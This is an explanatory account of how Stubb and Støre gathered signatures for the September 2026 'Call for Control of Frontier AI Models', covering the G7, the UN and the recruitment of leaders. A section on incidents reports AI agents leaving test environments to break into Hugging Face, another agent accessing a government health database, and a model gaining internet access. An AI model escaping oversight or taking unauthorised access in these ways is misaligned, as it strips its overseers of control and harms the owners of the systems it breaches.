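# How Stubb and Støre assembled the twenty-country AI statement of September 2026

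## The statement in brief, and the people and institutions behind it

On 21 September 2026, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway published "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" (the Call), a short statement about the most capable artificial intelligence systems. The official text (Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) has 22 signatories. They are leaders or ministers of 20 countries, including two from Finland, and the president of the European Commission, the European Union's executive. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing of their models before release, governments to share reports of serious safety incidents, and members of the United Nations to explore a new international institution for AI. Neither the United States nor China, home to most of the leading developers, signed.

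### Stubb and Støre

Both initiators came to AI from foreign policy. Stubb, a former foreign minister and prime minister, became president in March 2024. Støre, prime minister since October 2021, is a career diplomat who served as foreign minister under Jens Stoltenberg, later secretary general of NATO, as Norway's News in English reported in *Phone call to Putin stirs up some static* (2026). Their terms as foreign ministers overlapped from 2008 to 2011. Støre had already treated AI as a matter for government in a speech published on the Norwegian government's site as *Opening address by the Prime Minister at the Cutting Edge AI seminar*, which had control as one of its four headings.

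The Finnish president has more power over foreign policy than over domestic policy. Finns elect the president directly, for six years and at most two consecutive terms, according to *Highest state bodies* on Suomi.fi, the state's public-service portal. The constitutional lawyer Antero Jyränki (2007), in *Presidential Elements in Government*, called the conduct of foreign policy the most remarkable power of the office. The president exercises it "in co-operation with the Government". *Decision making*, from the Office of the President, explains that for most matters the president meets the Cabinet Committee on Foreign and Security Policy, or contacts the prime minister or the responsible minister, usually the foreign minister. Only matters of wide or profound importance may require a discussion with the whole Government. If the president and the Government disagree, Parliament's position decides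 the matter, according to the Finnish Ministry of Justice in *The President and the Government Direct Foreign Policy*.

On European Union matters, however, the Government prepares Finland's positions and the prime minister takes the lead. AI involves both EU matters and foreign policy, since much of the AI law that applies in Finland comes from the EU, while a new institution under the UN is a foreign policy question. This is probably why the prime minister, Petteri Orpo, signed alongside Stubb, making Finland the only country with two signatories. Stubb's office gave no reason for the double signature in its release of 21 September.

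Norway needed only one name on the statement, the prime minister's, because it has no directly elected president to share the work of governing. Its constitution formally vests executive power in the king, but the cabinet exercises it, and the prime minister leads the cabinet for as long as the parliament, the Storting, tolerates it. The Storting must consent to treaties of special importance and to any treaty that requires new legislation, but a prime minister can sign a political statement without its consent.

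Finland joined the EU in 1995, and *The Constitution of Finland* (Ministry of Justice, Finland, 1999) now records its membership in the first section. Norway is outside the EU but adopts much of its law through the European Economic Area. The EU's AI Act, for instance, is "set to become Norwegian law", according to *EU AI collaboration under the spotlight in Norway* by Havtil, Norway's regulator for the offshore industry. Unlike Stubb's Finland, Støre's Norway has no vote on the European AI rules it will apply and no seat when the EU's leaders meet.

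Stubb and Støre presented the Call as joint work from the start. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), the Finnish-language announcement from the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland, named both men as the Call's originators and quoted them in turn. A month later they worked together again on a much riskier subject, the war in Ukraine. On 27 October they telephoned Vladimir Putin together from Helsinki, in consultation with Kyiv. According to the Office's *President Stubb and Prime Minister Støre held a phone call with President* (2026), they did so as leaders of their own countries and not on behalf of Europe. Denmark's prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, who had signed the Call five weeks earlier, complained that nobody had coordinated the phone call with the other Europeans and said that one should hold Europe together "instead of going solo", as Balgaard and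 Rønning (2026) reported in *Mette Frederiksen kritiserer Putin-samtale*.

### What a joint leaders' statement is

A joint leaders' statement is a text that several leaders issue under their own names to make a shared position public. It has no legal force, and it doesn't need to be ratified by a parliament or registered with any office. A leader joins by agreeing to be listed, and that agreement can take any form. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed by text message. The list can also stay open after publication. Stubb's office kept the Call open to further leaders, and a day after it was published, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries.

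Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told the Norwegian broadcaster NRK that the Call contains no legally binding sentence (Eriksen, 2026, *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*). He said there is no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. He called it a promise to want to make rules, and "not the rules themselves".

A treaty, by contrast, is a written agreement between states under international law. States negotiate its wording, sign it and usually ratify it at home before it binds them, which can take years. In Finland, Parliament must confirm the country's entry into international obligations, according to the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland. The national signatories of the Call all had the rank to conclude a treaty. Each was a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, and the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties,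 the 1969 agreement on how states make treaties, lets holders of those offices conclude one without special authorisation. But the signatories only "call for" testing and ask UN members to "explore" an institution, which does not commit their states to anything.

A UN resolution also differs from a leaders' statement because it is an act of the organisation. The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopts resolutions by vote or by consensus. Most resolutions only recommend, so they have little more legal force than a leaders' statement, but they can set up a body, give it a mandate and fund it. Any state that dislikes a draft can try to amend it or vote against it. Stubb and Støre faced no such opposition because they chose whom to ask, but their statement doesn't commit the UN to anything.

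In the months before, governments had also used non-binding statements for quite different ends. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes Pax Silica, an American initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. The State Department launched it in December 2025 with a non-binding declaration. At its second summit, in June 2026, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica that month and were still free to sign the Call in September, because neither the Pax Silica declaration nor the Call is binding.

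Morten Goodwin, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder, thinks such a text will not change anything in the short run. He told Eriksen that a signature from Støre does not steer what an American AI company explores or develops. Norway's minister for digitalisation, Torgeir Micaelsen, faced the same question on the day of publication and partly conceded the point. *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ* (Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen, 2026) reports his answer that Norway has little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means it has, because a few companies in a few countries lead the research. The two positions are compatible, since Goodwin is talking about the direct effect on companies, which is nil, and Micaelsen about a first step towards rules that other instruments would have to supply. An institution of the kind the signatories want would need a treaty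 or a resolution, so a fair test of the Call is whether any state goes on to propose one.

### Frontier AI models and the vocabulary of control

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones are released. "General-purpose" means that the same model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, answering medical questions or planning a cyberattack. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the companies that build frontier models. The signatories did not define the term. Stubb's office, writing in Finnish, referred to "the most advanced" AI models.

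A political text can be that vague, but a government needs more precision to act on particular models. Under US Executive Order 14409, which Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, officials designate "covered frontier models" through a classified process, and developers may then give the government up to 30 days of access before release. The scheme is voluntary, and Tanner and colleagues point out that the order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence.

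Pre-deployment testing means testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before its release. Independent evaluation means that qualified people outside the company assess the model, which they can do only if the company gives them enough access to it. In the Call, the signatories want these measures to be mandatory. Some of this already happens by agreement. In May 2026 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office, announced arrangements for pre-deployment evaluation with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It already had arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

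The other two terms concern states. Verification is how one state or body checks that others keep to agreed rules, much as inspectors do in nuclear arms control. A capability threshold is an agreed level of AI ability that triggers some action, such as a meeting of governments, once a model reaches it.

### The United Nations bodies

The General Assembly begins a new session every September, and heads of state and government come to New York for its high-level week to give speeches and meet one another. The high-level week of the 81st session (UNGA81) began the day after the Call appeared in 2026. Støre said in the joint announcement that he and his partners would promote the matter there.

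The Security Council has 15 members and the main responsibility for international peace and security. Under the UN Charter, all member states must carry out its decisions. Ten members serve two-year terms. The other five, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, are permanent, and each can veto a resolution. None of the five signed the Call, and the Council could make a binding decision on AI only if none of them vetoed it.

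The UN was discussing AI well before 2026. According to the UN, Secretary-General António Guterres warned the General Assembly in 2017 that the technology could affect jobs, global security and "the very fabric of societies". An advisory body urged global governance of AI in 2023, and in 2024 member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology that led to two institutions.

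The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a group of 40 experts from all five UN regions, co-chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. It assesses evidence on AI, roughly as the UN's climate panel does on global warming. Its first report, presented in Geneva in July 2026, found that the amount of software work AI agents can do on their own doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lag behind. Bengio and Ressa deliberately made no policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the Panel's work. This protects the Panel's standing with governments that disagree about regulation, but it leaves others to work out what to do.

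Governments are supposed to take up that question in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the General Assembly established by resolution 79/325. Ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia chaired its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues describe it as the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states together with companies, researchers and civil society. In the more than 1,500 written submissions sent beforehand, governments put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and expertise, while most other groups put safety first. When Stubb, Støre and the other signatories ask for access to scientific expertise "across all regions", they address the governments' priority as well as their own.

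The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, when its present mandate ends. The Panel's mandate runs for three years. Neither body can set a binding standard, inspect a developer or summon states when a model crosses a threshold.

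## June to mid-September 2026: how control of AI became a matter for heads of government

The G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, held its 2026 summit at Évian-les-Bains in France from 15 to 17 June. AI was already on the agenda, but it became urgent a few days before the summit, when the Trump administration imposed export controls on the latest models from Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. According to The Next Web's *Canada's Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*, Anthropic shut down its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as a result, and users everywhere outside the United States, including those in allied countries, lost access to them.

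*G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance* (Kirton, 2026), a commentary from the University of Toronto's G7 Research Group, describes this as the second shock in a short time for the other G7 leaders. The first was the release of Mythos, which had shown how vulnerable the cyber defences of governments, armed forces and companies were. The commentary calls the American ban an executive order. This is probably a mistake, since Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* treats the export controls as separate from that month's executive order, which set up voluntary testing.

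The two shocks raised different problems. Governments had a reason to restrict who may use models that can break into well-defended computer systems, and a reason to depend less on models that another government can withdraw. European governments arrived at Évian worried mainly about their dependence. They had long feared an American "kill switch", meaning that Washington could turn off technology their economies relied on. The loss of the Anthropic models confirmed that fear and strengthened the case for European technology, according to Euronews' *AI takes centre stage at G7* (2026). Earlier in June, the EU had published a package to reduce its dependence on American cloud companies. India proposed a $5 billion fund for national AI after the suspension, and the British company Cosine was trying to recruit BT, HSBC and BAE for a British frontier model.

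On 14 June, during a visit to Ireland, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, told reporters that the loss of Mythos and Fable showed what can happen when countries rely too heavily on certain models. He said nobody had done anything wrong, but it would be wrong to accept the situation and not diversify. He compared it to 2008, when the links between a few large banks nearly brought down the financial system. Carney had run the Bank of Canada during that crisis and the Bank of England afterwards. Ten days before these remarks, he had launched a $2.3 billion national AI strategy that included a national supercomputer, so the American ban supported a policy he had already chosen.

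Carney's government had commercial reasons for this argument too. Fortune (2026) noted that more than 70% of Canada's exports go to the United States and that Carney wanted to double the rest within a decade. On the Friday before the summit, he had discussed AI for 45 minutes with its host, French president Emmanuel Macron. He expected no quick success and told reporters that the summit would produce no "mission accomplished banner".

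### The lunch with the executives

On Wednesday 17 June, the last day of the summit, the leaders had a long working lunch with the heads of AI companies. Kirton writes that this was only the second time G7 leaders had met private-sector representatives in a formal session of the summit. The first was with internet executives at Deauville in 2011. Kirton thought the session necessary because no G7 leader was an expert on AI and all had minimal knowledge of its latest developments.

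Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind attended, as did the heads of the French company Mistral AI and the Canadian company Cohere. Trump brought his secretaries of state, the treasury and commerce. Carney, Macron, the British prime minister Keir Starmer and the German chancellor Friedrich Merz also attended, along with guests from outside the G7 such as Egypt's president. Two of these leaders, Carney and Merz, signed the Call three months later.

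The lunch was private, so what is known about it comes from people who had an interest in how it was portrayed. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, briefed reporters, and two unnamed people described the discussion to CNBC. The other companies did not immediately answer when Axios asked what the group had discussed.

Amodei and Hassabis argued for a US-led coalition that would shape international rules and standards for AI, according to two CNBC sources cited in Constantin (2026), *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. Amodei's version covered three subjects, according to ICT Business' *Tech Bosses Urged G7 to Support US-Led AI Group*. Members would agree on who may use frontier models and on what terms ("structured access"), trade chips and critical components among themselves under a framework that excluded China, and respond together to the risks of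 AI in cybersecurity, bioterrorism and intelligence.

Altman proposed something narrower: a formal international forum to set testing standards that all countries would accept. An OpenAI official told Semafor that Altman was the first chief executive to speak. Lehane said afterwards that countries and companies were "coalescing" around a forum for "the different democratic countries", with the United States in the lead. He hoped agreed standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models".

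That last remark shows what each side stood to gain. An ally that had just lost access to Fable and Mythos could hope to regain and keep access to such models by agreeing to common safety standards. The companies could hope to keep their foreign customers. They would also prefer one set of rules to the eight Kirton expected if the G7 members and the EU each legislated alone. Carney was willing to let Washington lead, according to Constantin. The next day, Hemmadi (2026) quoted Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, who also spoke of "a consensus around figuring out a way to align standards between the democracies".

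But the leaders committed themselves to nothing at Évian. Trump called the meeting "excellent" and told reporters that AI was "both great and could be bad", and that "we have to be careful with it". Kirton had been hopeful before the lunch because G7 members have a fairly good record of keeping their promises on AI and quantum technology. He put their compliance at 74% overall, and at 91% for the digital promises of the 2025 summit. Brookings, an American research institute, advised the G7 to accept the executives' offer only if governments and civil society helped to set the standards and the standards were enforceable, so that a company could not help to write one and then ignore it.

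### Carney and the Financial Stability Board

During the lunch, Carney compared Altman's proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which Carney had chaired from 2011 to 2018. The comparison first became known through OpenAI. A company official told Semafor about it, and Hemmadi names Lehane as the source. OpenAI had an interest in reporting that a G7 leader liked its idea, but the account is probably accurate, because Carney made the same comparison publicly in September.

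The G20, the group of large economies that includes China and India as well as the G7, set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 after the financial crisis. According to the board's *FSB Chair warns of risks arising from frontier Artificial Intelligence (AI) models* (2026), it brings together the authorities responsible for financial stability in 24 countries and jurisdictions, international financial institutions, groupings of regulators and committees of central bank experts. Its secretariat is at the Bank for International Settlements in Basel. Six regional groups connect it with about 70 more jurisdictions.

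The FSB's members set standards by consensus, so a determined minority can hold up a decision. Its charter creates no legal rights or obligations, and the FSB cannot fine a bank or overrule a government. A standard binds a member country's banks only after that country has written it into its own law or supervisory rules. Members also accept peer review, in which officials from other countries examine how far a member has carried out what it agreed to. The FSB publishes the findings, and a government that has fallen behind faces embarrassment but no penalty.

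A rule from Carney's time as chair shows how this works. In 2008 governments had used public money to rescue large banks because they feared that a collapse would damage the rest of the economy. In November 2015 the FSB issued a standard requiring the world's largest banks to hold enough capital and long-term debt to absorb their own losses if they failed. The US Federal Reserve adopted it as a rule in 2016, and the EU put it into law in 2019. No treaty was necessary, but the standard still took four years to become law on both sides of the Atlantic, even though governments had been supervising banks for generations.

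This understandably appealed to a former central banker, since governments could create such a body quickly, and a state that refuses to sign a treaty might still send officials to a committee. The analogy is weaker on enforcement. Every FSB member has its own banks to supervise, so each can apply the standards it accepts, but few countries have a company that builds frontier models. If the United States declined to apply an AI standard, the other members could only keep untested models out of their own markets. That was a weak threat in June, when they had just lost access to two of the best models.

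Membership would be another difficulty. China belongs to the FSB, but Lehane spoke of a forum for democracies and Amodei wanted a trade framework without China. A body with the FSB's membership would therefore differ from the one the executives proposed. It would also leave out the Call's two initiators, Finland and Norway, which are not FSB members in their own right. Stubb and Støre had reason to prefer the United Nations, where both countries have a vote.

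In a letter dated 31 August, Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England and current chair of the FSB, warned the G20 that the risks from frontier AI models "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*). Bailey was concerned about the financial system, which is the FSB's responsibility, whereas Carney's idea was to give AI its own board.

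In the week before the Call appeared, Carney spoke in favour of a worldwide body for "technology stability", modelled on the FSB, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026). He also raised the proposal with other leaders. His minister for AI, Evan Solomon, then took it to ministers of other G20 countries on 18 September and to G7 counterparts on 22 September, the day after the Call's publication.

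Solomon said that the board would evaluate AI models before their release. This goes well beyond the role of the FSB, which leaves national supervisors to inspect individual banks. The board would need technical staff and, above all, access to unreleased models. American companies own most of these, so they or their government would have to agree. Asked on 23 September whether Canada was leading the effort, Solomon turned to domestic matters (The Canadian Press, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*, 2026). On 3 December he was still telling reporters that governments needed to set something up very quickly (Karadeglija, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*, 2026).

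Carney's board and the institution in the Call are separate proposals, though they resemble each other and he supported both in the same week. Solomon pursued the board through the G7 and the G20, while the Call addressed the members of the UN.

### The warnings of September

The leaders had worried in June about losing access to the best models, but the people who built those models said publicly in September that they might lose control of them.

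More than 1,000 AI workers in the United States had signed an appeal to slow development by 16 September, when the Norwegian news agency NTB mentioned it in *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026). This may be the letter from more than 1,300 technology employees that Fitzgerald mentioned on 31 August. If so, the appeal came before the executives spoke out and before the individual warnings that made headlines in September.

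Two Anthropic researchers warned about AI. Jacob Coxon resigned with what Chan (2026), in *The king and AI*, called "a grave warning" about the technology's potential risks. In the week of 7 September, Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at the company, wrote on X that "we" really believe AI could wipe out all human beings, according to NTB's Norwegian translation. Hubinger personally put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade.

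Hubinger offered the figure as a personal belief, and nobody can check it because there is no comparable event to calculate it from. A politician could still take it seriously because Hubinger worked at one of the leading developers and was warning about the kind of system the company builds.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, responded to Coxon's resignation with an essay. Chan reports that in it he said the industry might need to slow down, and proposed that companies and countries coordinate a plan for doing so. In June he had asked governments for a coalition to manage access, trade and shared risks. Now he was also asking for help with slowing down. Companies need governments for this because a company that slows down alone gives its competitors time to overtake it, and competitors that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law. Even if all the American companies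 agreed, they would still have to worry about China.

Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen reported in Norway that Altman fully supported Amodei. NTB also counted Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI builds the Grok models, among the industry leaders who had recently warned about the development of AI. Støre thought it important that three heads of the largest American AI companies were warning about their own businesses, and he began telephoning colleagues abroad about it. Chan describes the industry as a whole as divided over a slowdown.

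Trump rejected the warnings on 14 September, calling fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. In June he had told reporters at Évian that AI "could be bad". The two remarks do not strictly contradict each other, because someone can think AI dangerous without believing it will kill everybody. His administration had also restricted Anthropic's models on security grounds and arranged for voluntary testing. But the executives' plans of June had depended on American leadership, and after 14 September a government that shared Hubinger's fears could hardly expect Trump to organise a response to them. Stubb and Støre published their Call a week later. No document shows that Trump's remark prompted them, and NTB reported on 16 September that Støre had contacted other leaders because of the companies' warnings.

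Calls for control were also coming from well outside the industry. Days before the General Assembly's new session opened, the UN secretary-general named runaway AI as one of "three existential threats", alongside the climate crisis and growing inequality, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). On 17 September King Charles III hosted senior figures from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Nvidia at Dumfries House in Scotland, where he called the pace of development "deeply concerning" and asked whether the world did not need "sufficient means of control before it is all too late". British monarchs usually avoid political controversy, so the speech is some evidence that the demand had become widely acceptable. The speech committed nobody to anything, and the British government did not sign the Call four days later.

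### The incidents to which the Call refers

The Call cited events that had already happened rather than relying on forecasts of human extinction. It said AI systems had recently been seen "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". That sentence names no company or case, so matching it to particular incidents requires inference.

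In July 2026 a large group of autonomous AI agents built by OpenAI left the company's test environments and worked together to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to the Center on International Cooperation, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI described the incident in a brief published as the General Assembly was opening.

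The break-in was public knowledge at least three weeks before the Call appeared. Fitzgerald wrote about it on 31 August, and OpenAI had by then called it a "warning shot". Any leader who agreed to sign in September, or that leader's advisers, could have read about it in the newspapers. The words about "exploiting vulnerabilities" may also partly reflect concern about Mythos, which had alarmed the G7 governments before Évian. However, Kirton describes Mythos's ability to expose weak defences, which is different from a model escaping its tests.

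A second case became public on 23 September, two days after the Call appeared, when Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The case fits the end of the sentence, since a government database is a real-world system. Albanese had signed the Call and may have known about the breach when it appeared, but the other signatories could not have learned of it from any public source by then.

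OpenAI's pause in September cannot have prompted the Call either. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. It described the episode in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published in November. When the pause began, one day before the Call appeared, Støre had already been in contact with other leaders for at least four days. The model's internet access also cannot have been one of the incidents the signatories had in mind, unless OpenAI had privately told governments about it.

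## 15 to 21 September: collecting signatures by phone and text message

On Tuesday 15 September Støre spoke about AI in schools at the national congress of his Labour Party. He seems to have talked to the news agency NTB the same day, and the interview appeared at 7:19 the next morning. In it he compared the heads of the AI companies, who had just warned about their own products, with arms makers. If three heads of military companies had said they were losing control of what they produced, he said, "we would have intervened".

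Norway could intervene against an arms maker on its own soil, because governments license such companies and can stop their exports. But the AI companies were American, as Støre stressed, and he could neither inspect them nor order them to stop. He said he was therefore in close contact with colleagues abroad to work out a political response. He was also ready to discuss AI with them at the UN General Assembly the following week.

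Støre mentioned neither Stubb nor a joint statement, but the two had already agreed on one if a second NTB story, from the day the Call appeared, is right. According to that story, carried by Digi.no as *Norge tar initiativ til internasjonal KI-kontroll* (2026), the idea came up "a week ago" at a dinner of European leaders in Rovaniemi, in northern Finland, and Støre and Stubb agreed there to front it.

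The interview of 16 September is better evidence of what motivated Støre, since he gave it before anyone knew whether other leaders would sign. NTB gave its account of the dinner after the signatures had come in. It named no source, but it had interviewed Støre for the story, so the account probably came from him or his staff.

### The dinner in Rovaniemi

Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, had invited a group of European leaders to a summit on Arctic security on 13 and 14 September. He included Støre, although Norway is outside the EU. The Barents Observer's *Støre heads to Rovaniemi for Arctic security talks* cites Russia's war in Ukraine, doubts about Donald Trump's commitment to NATO, and climate change as the background. AI was not among the reasons for the meeting. High North News reported beforehand that the leaders would have a working dinner with Stubb on Sunday 13 September,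 which is probably the dinner NTB meant.

The guest list included several possible first recruits. High North News expected the leaders of seven countries besides the Finnish hosts. Three of them, Friedrich Merz of Germany, Mette Frederiksen of Denmark and Kristen Michal of Estonia, signed the Call eight days later. Latvia's president also signed, although the expected guest was its prime minister, Andris Kulbergs. Donald Tusk of Poland, Gitanas Nausėda of Lithuania and Nicușor Dan of Romania did not sign, nor did António Costa, the president of the European Council. Ursula von der Leyen of the European Commission signed, although she was not on the list.

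So the dinner was not simply the first round of signatures. High North News published its list before the summit, and neither it nor NTB reported what Stubb and Støre said to the others at the table. The two men may have made their agreement privately at the dinner and started recruiting the next day. Tusk may have refused to sign, or they may never have asked him.

Finland's double signature may have had another reason besides the division of powers between president and government. Orpo hosted the summit where the idea arose, and leaving him out would have been awkward.

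### A week on the telephone

NTB described the week after the dinner as one of hectic telephoning with countries in the east, west, south and north. This way of working suited Støre, who had told NTB in the earlier interview that he averaged two and a half hours a day on his mobile phone and described it as a tool for doing office business outside the office.

By the afternoon of Monday 21 September, the signatories included leaders or ministers from Canada, Australia, Kenya, the United Arab Emirates, Türkiye, Singapore, South Africa and several EU countries. NTB did not report when each of them agreed, so it is impossible to tell how long signatories such as Kenya's president, William Ruto, had to consider the text.

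Støre told NTB that he had spoken to the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, "two days ago". NTB mentioned that Støre was on his way to Canada on Sunday and may have interviewed him then or on Monday, which would put the conversation on 18 or 19 September. According to Støre, Guterres welcomed the initiative and would probably make AI one of the main points of his speech to the General Assembly. Støre is the only source for this, but it is plausible because Guterres had already named runaway AI as an existential threat. If this was their first conversation about the Call, Guterres heard of it two or three days before its publication, although it asks UN members to consider a new institution.

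Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates signed through their foreign ministers rather than their leaders, so the request probably went to the foreign ministry, or a president or monarch passed it on. Stubb and Støre had both been foreign ministers and would have known whom to call.

Stubb must have done part of the recruiting, but his share is harder to describe because NTB's interviews were with Støre, and the anecdote that made the recruitment famous also involves Støre.

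### Carney's reply within ten minutes

*The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026), a Wall Street Journal report of 23 September, opens with Støre texting Mark Carney, hoping to win his support for a plan to design a new framework for regulating AI. Støre said Carney replied within ten minutes, "Of course. We're in."

Støre is the reporters' source for both the reply and its speed. He had a motive to tell the story, because it made the initiative look irresistible, but he had little reason to invent it, since Carney did sign and could easily have contradicted a false quotation.

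It is less certain what Carney agreed to. The reporters call it a "nascent plan", so he may have agreed to the idea without seeing the text of the Call and left the wording to his officials.

The date of the message is also uncertain. Zeff and colleagues place it "around the same time" as Carney's meeting with the French president, Emmanuel Macron, on Saint-Pierre and Miquelon, a French archipelago off Newfoundland. That meeting took place on Sunday 20 September. But Digi.no reported that Støre was already travelling to Canada that day for talks with Carney about AI, and he probably would not have made the trip if Carney had not yet heard of the plan. Either Støre sent the message a few days before the island meeting, or he sent it that weekend to get a formal yes from Carney, who already knew about the plan. In both cases, Carney took longer than ten minutes to make up his mind about AI.

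He had good reasons to agree quickly. His own proposal for a "technology stability" board was already circulating, and he knew both initiators well. In March 2026 he had been in Oslo for a summit with the Nordic leaders. A month later he received Stubb in Canada, on the first visit by a Finnish president in 12 years, and they discussed how like-minded countries could work together, according to the office of the Prime Minister of Canada. Norway and Canada had also agreed to cooperate more closely on the safety of AI models, according to the Norwegian government's *Norway collaborating with Canada on digital sovereignty and AI*. Because he already agreed with the sender about most of the matter, his response is weak evidence of how a leader with doubts would have responded.

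### What Carney and Macron said about AI

Carney's office published an official summary of the island meeting on the same Sunday afternoon. Most of it covers other subjects, such as space launches, defence, trade, wildfires, energy and the war in Ukraine, and one short paragraph covers AI. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney meets with President of France Emmanuel Macron* (2026), the two men built on the discussions at the G7 summit in Évian and emphasised that leading AI nations, "of which Canada and France are two, must collaborate". Carney added that Canada was a reliable partner in the responsible development of new technologies.

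The readout does not mention the Call, Støre, Stubb or the testing of models, but Zeff and colleagues write that Carney and Macron discussed AI regulation. Both accounts could be true, because governments leave a great deal out of readouts, and a statement due the next day would be an obvious omission. But the official record confirms only that the two leaders discussed cooperation between countries that are strong in AI. Finland and Norway would hardly belong to that group, since neither has a leading developer of frontier models.

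Macron was then pursuing AI in the Security Council, and he did not sign the Call. No source reports that Carney raised it with him, though it would have been natural to do so a day before its publication and with Støre on the way. The two leaders agreed to continue their talks in New York in the following days.

### Støre on the United States

Støre spoke to the Journal from Ottawa after a day of meetings with Carney, probably on Monday, the day the Call appeared, because he had been travelling on Sunday. He said that some leaders step forward and ask where they can take responsibility together. He then said that what he hears from Trump is that nothing matters except "beating China in the competition".

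This is Støre's summary of Trump's attitude, not a quotation of Trump. Other leaders and their aides likewise told the newspaper that they saw the United States as reluctant to deal with the risks of a technology on which its stock market and economic growth depend.

He was gentler with NTB, which asked how likely success was when leaders such as Trump had rejected more regulation. He answered that new challenges of this kind are never easy but that one "can't begin by giving up". He conceded that much would depend on China and the United States, and thought there was deep unease in both countries about AI's destructive potential. He also said that the G7, under French leadership, was working on its own ideas, and that if it agreed on something, the United States would be part of it.

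That last remark partly explains the choice of recruits. Støre did not need Trump's name on the Call if he expected to reach Washington through the G7. Asking for it could have done harm, because a public refusal from the country with the leading AI companies would have become the main news. But Norway is not in the G7, so he would have to rely on leaders of member countries. Carney was one of them and had already signed, and Macron held the G7 presidency.

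### Whether there was a group chat

The headline of the Journal's report refers to a "group chat", which to most readers means one message conversation shared by several people. But the only exchange quoted in the report's opening is between Støre and Carney. The line below the headline mentions "texts between the leaders of Canada, France and Norway", which could mean one conversation among all three or separate messages between pairs of them. Carney and Macron, meanwhile, were talking face to face.

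The headline is therefore weak evidence for a shared chat, and the opening does not support the idea that twenty leaders agreed on the Call in one. "Group chat" may also be only a figure of speech for leaders who are often in touch. The line below the headline names three countries, including France, which did not sign the Call, but not Finland, whose president was one of its two initiators. Zeff and colleagues are describing a wider push for AI controls, led by what they call a club of Western presidents and prime ministers, and the Call is one part of it. Their story therefore does little to explain how the leaders of Kazakhstan, Kenya or Singapore came to join.

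Stubb and Støre had jointly texted another leader before. On 18 January 2026 Støre sent Trump a short text message on behalf of both of them, and Trump replied shortly afterwards. Støre explained the next day, in the Norwegian Prime Minister's Office's *Statement from The Prime Minister* (2026), that they had opposed new American tariffs on Norway, Finland and other countries, urged de-escalation and proposed that the three speak by telephone on the 18th.

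The Journal described the habit in more detail in July, in a report that Lenta.ru's *Раскрыты приемы европейских лидеров в переписке с Трампом* (2026) summarised in Russian. Stubb and Støre edited their messages to Trump carefully and discussed which words to put in capital letters. Sometimes Støre preferred Stubb to press send. The Nordic leaders feared that the mere mention of Norway would remind Trump of the Nobel Peace Prize.

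By September, Stubb and Støre had practice in agreeing on a short text, choosing which of them should send it, and getting an answer within hours. They very likely used the same method for the Call, but the January message had one recipient and an urgent purpose, whereas a signature on a public statement usually also needs some work by officials. NTB reported phone calls and did not mention texts. The two men most likely combined calls, texts and ordinary diplomatic messages. Carney's ten-minute reply was probably their quickest success, or at least the one that made the best story.

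### Who wrote the text and who turned it down

Neither the Call nor the announcement by the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland names a drafter. The Finnish wording is that Stubb and Støre "have made" the appeal, which doesn't show who wrote the text.

A few small clues suggest that the master copy was kept in Oslo. The copy on the Norwegian government's website, to which Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen linked on the day of publication, has the word "final" in its file name, so at least one earlier version probably existed. Støre's name comes first even in the copy on Stubb's own website. After the two initiators and Orpo, the countries follow in English alphabetical order, except that Spain comes before South Africa. That order is correct in Norwegian, because South Africa is Sør-Afrika and ø is one of the last letters of the alphabet. All this would fit a Norwegian official who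 kept the master copy and added names as they arrived, but it would also fit a Finn who put Støre first out of courtesy and misplaced Spain in a hurry.

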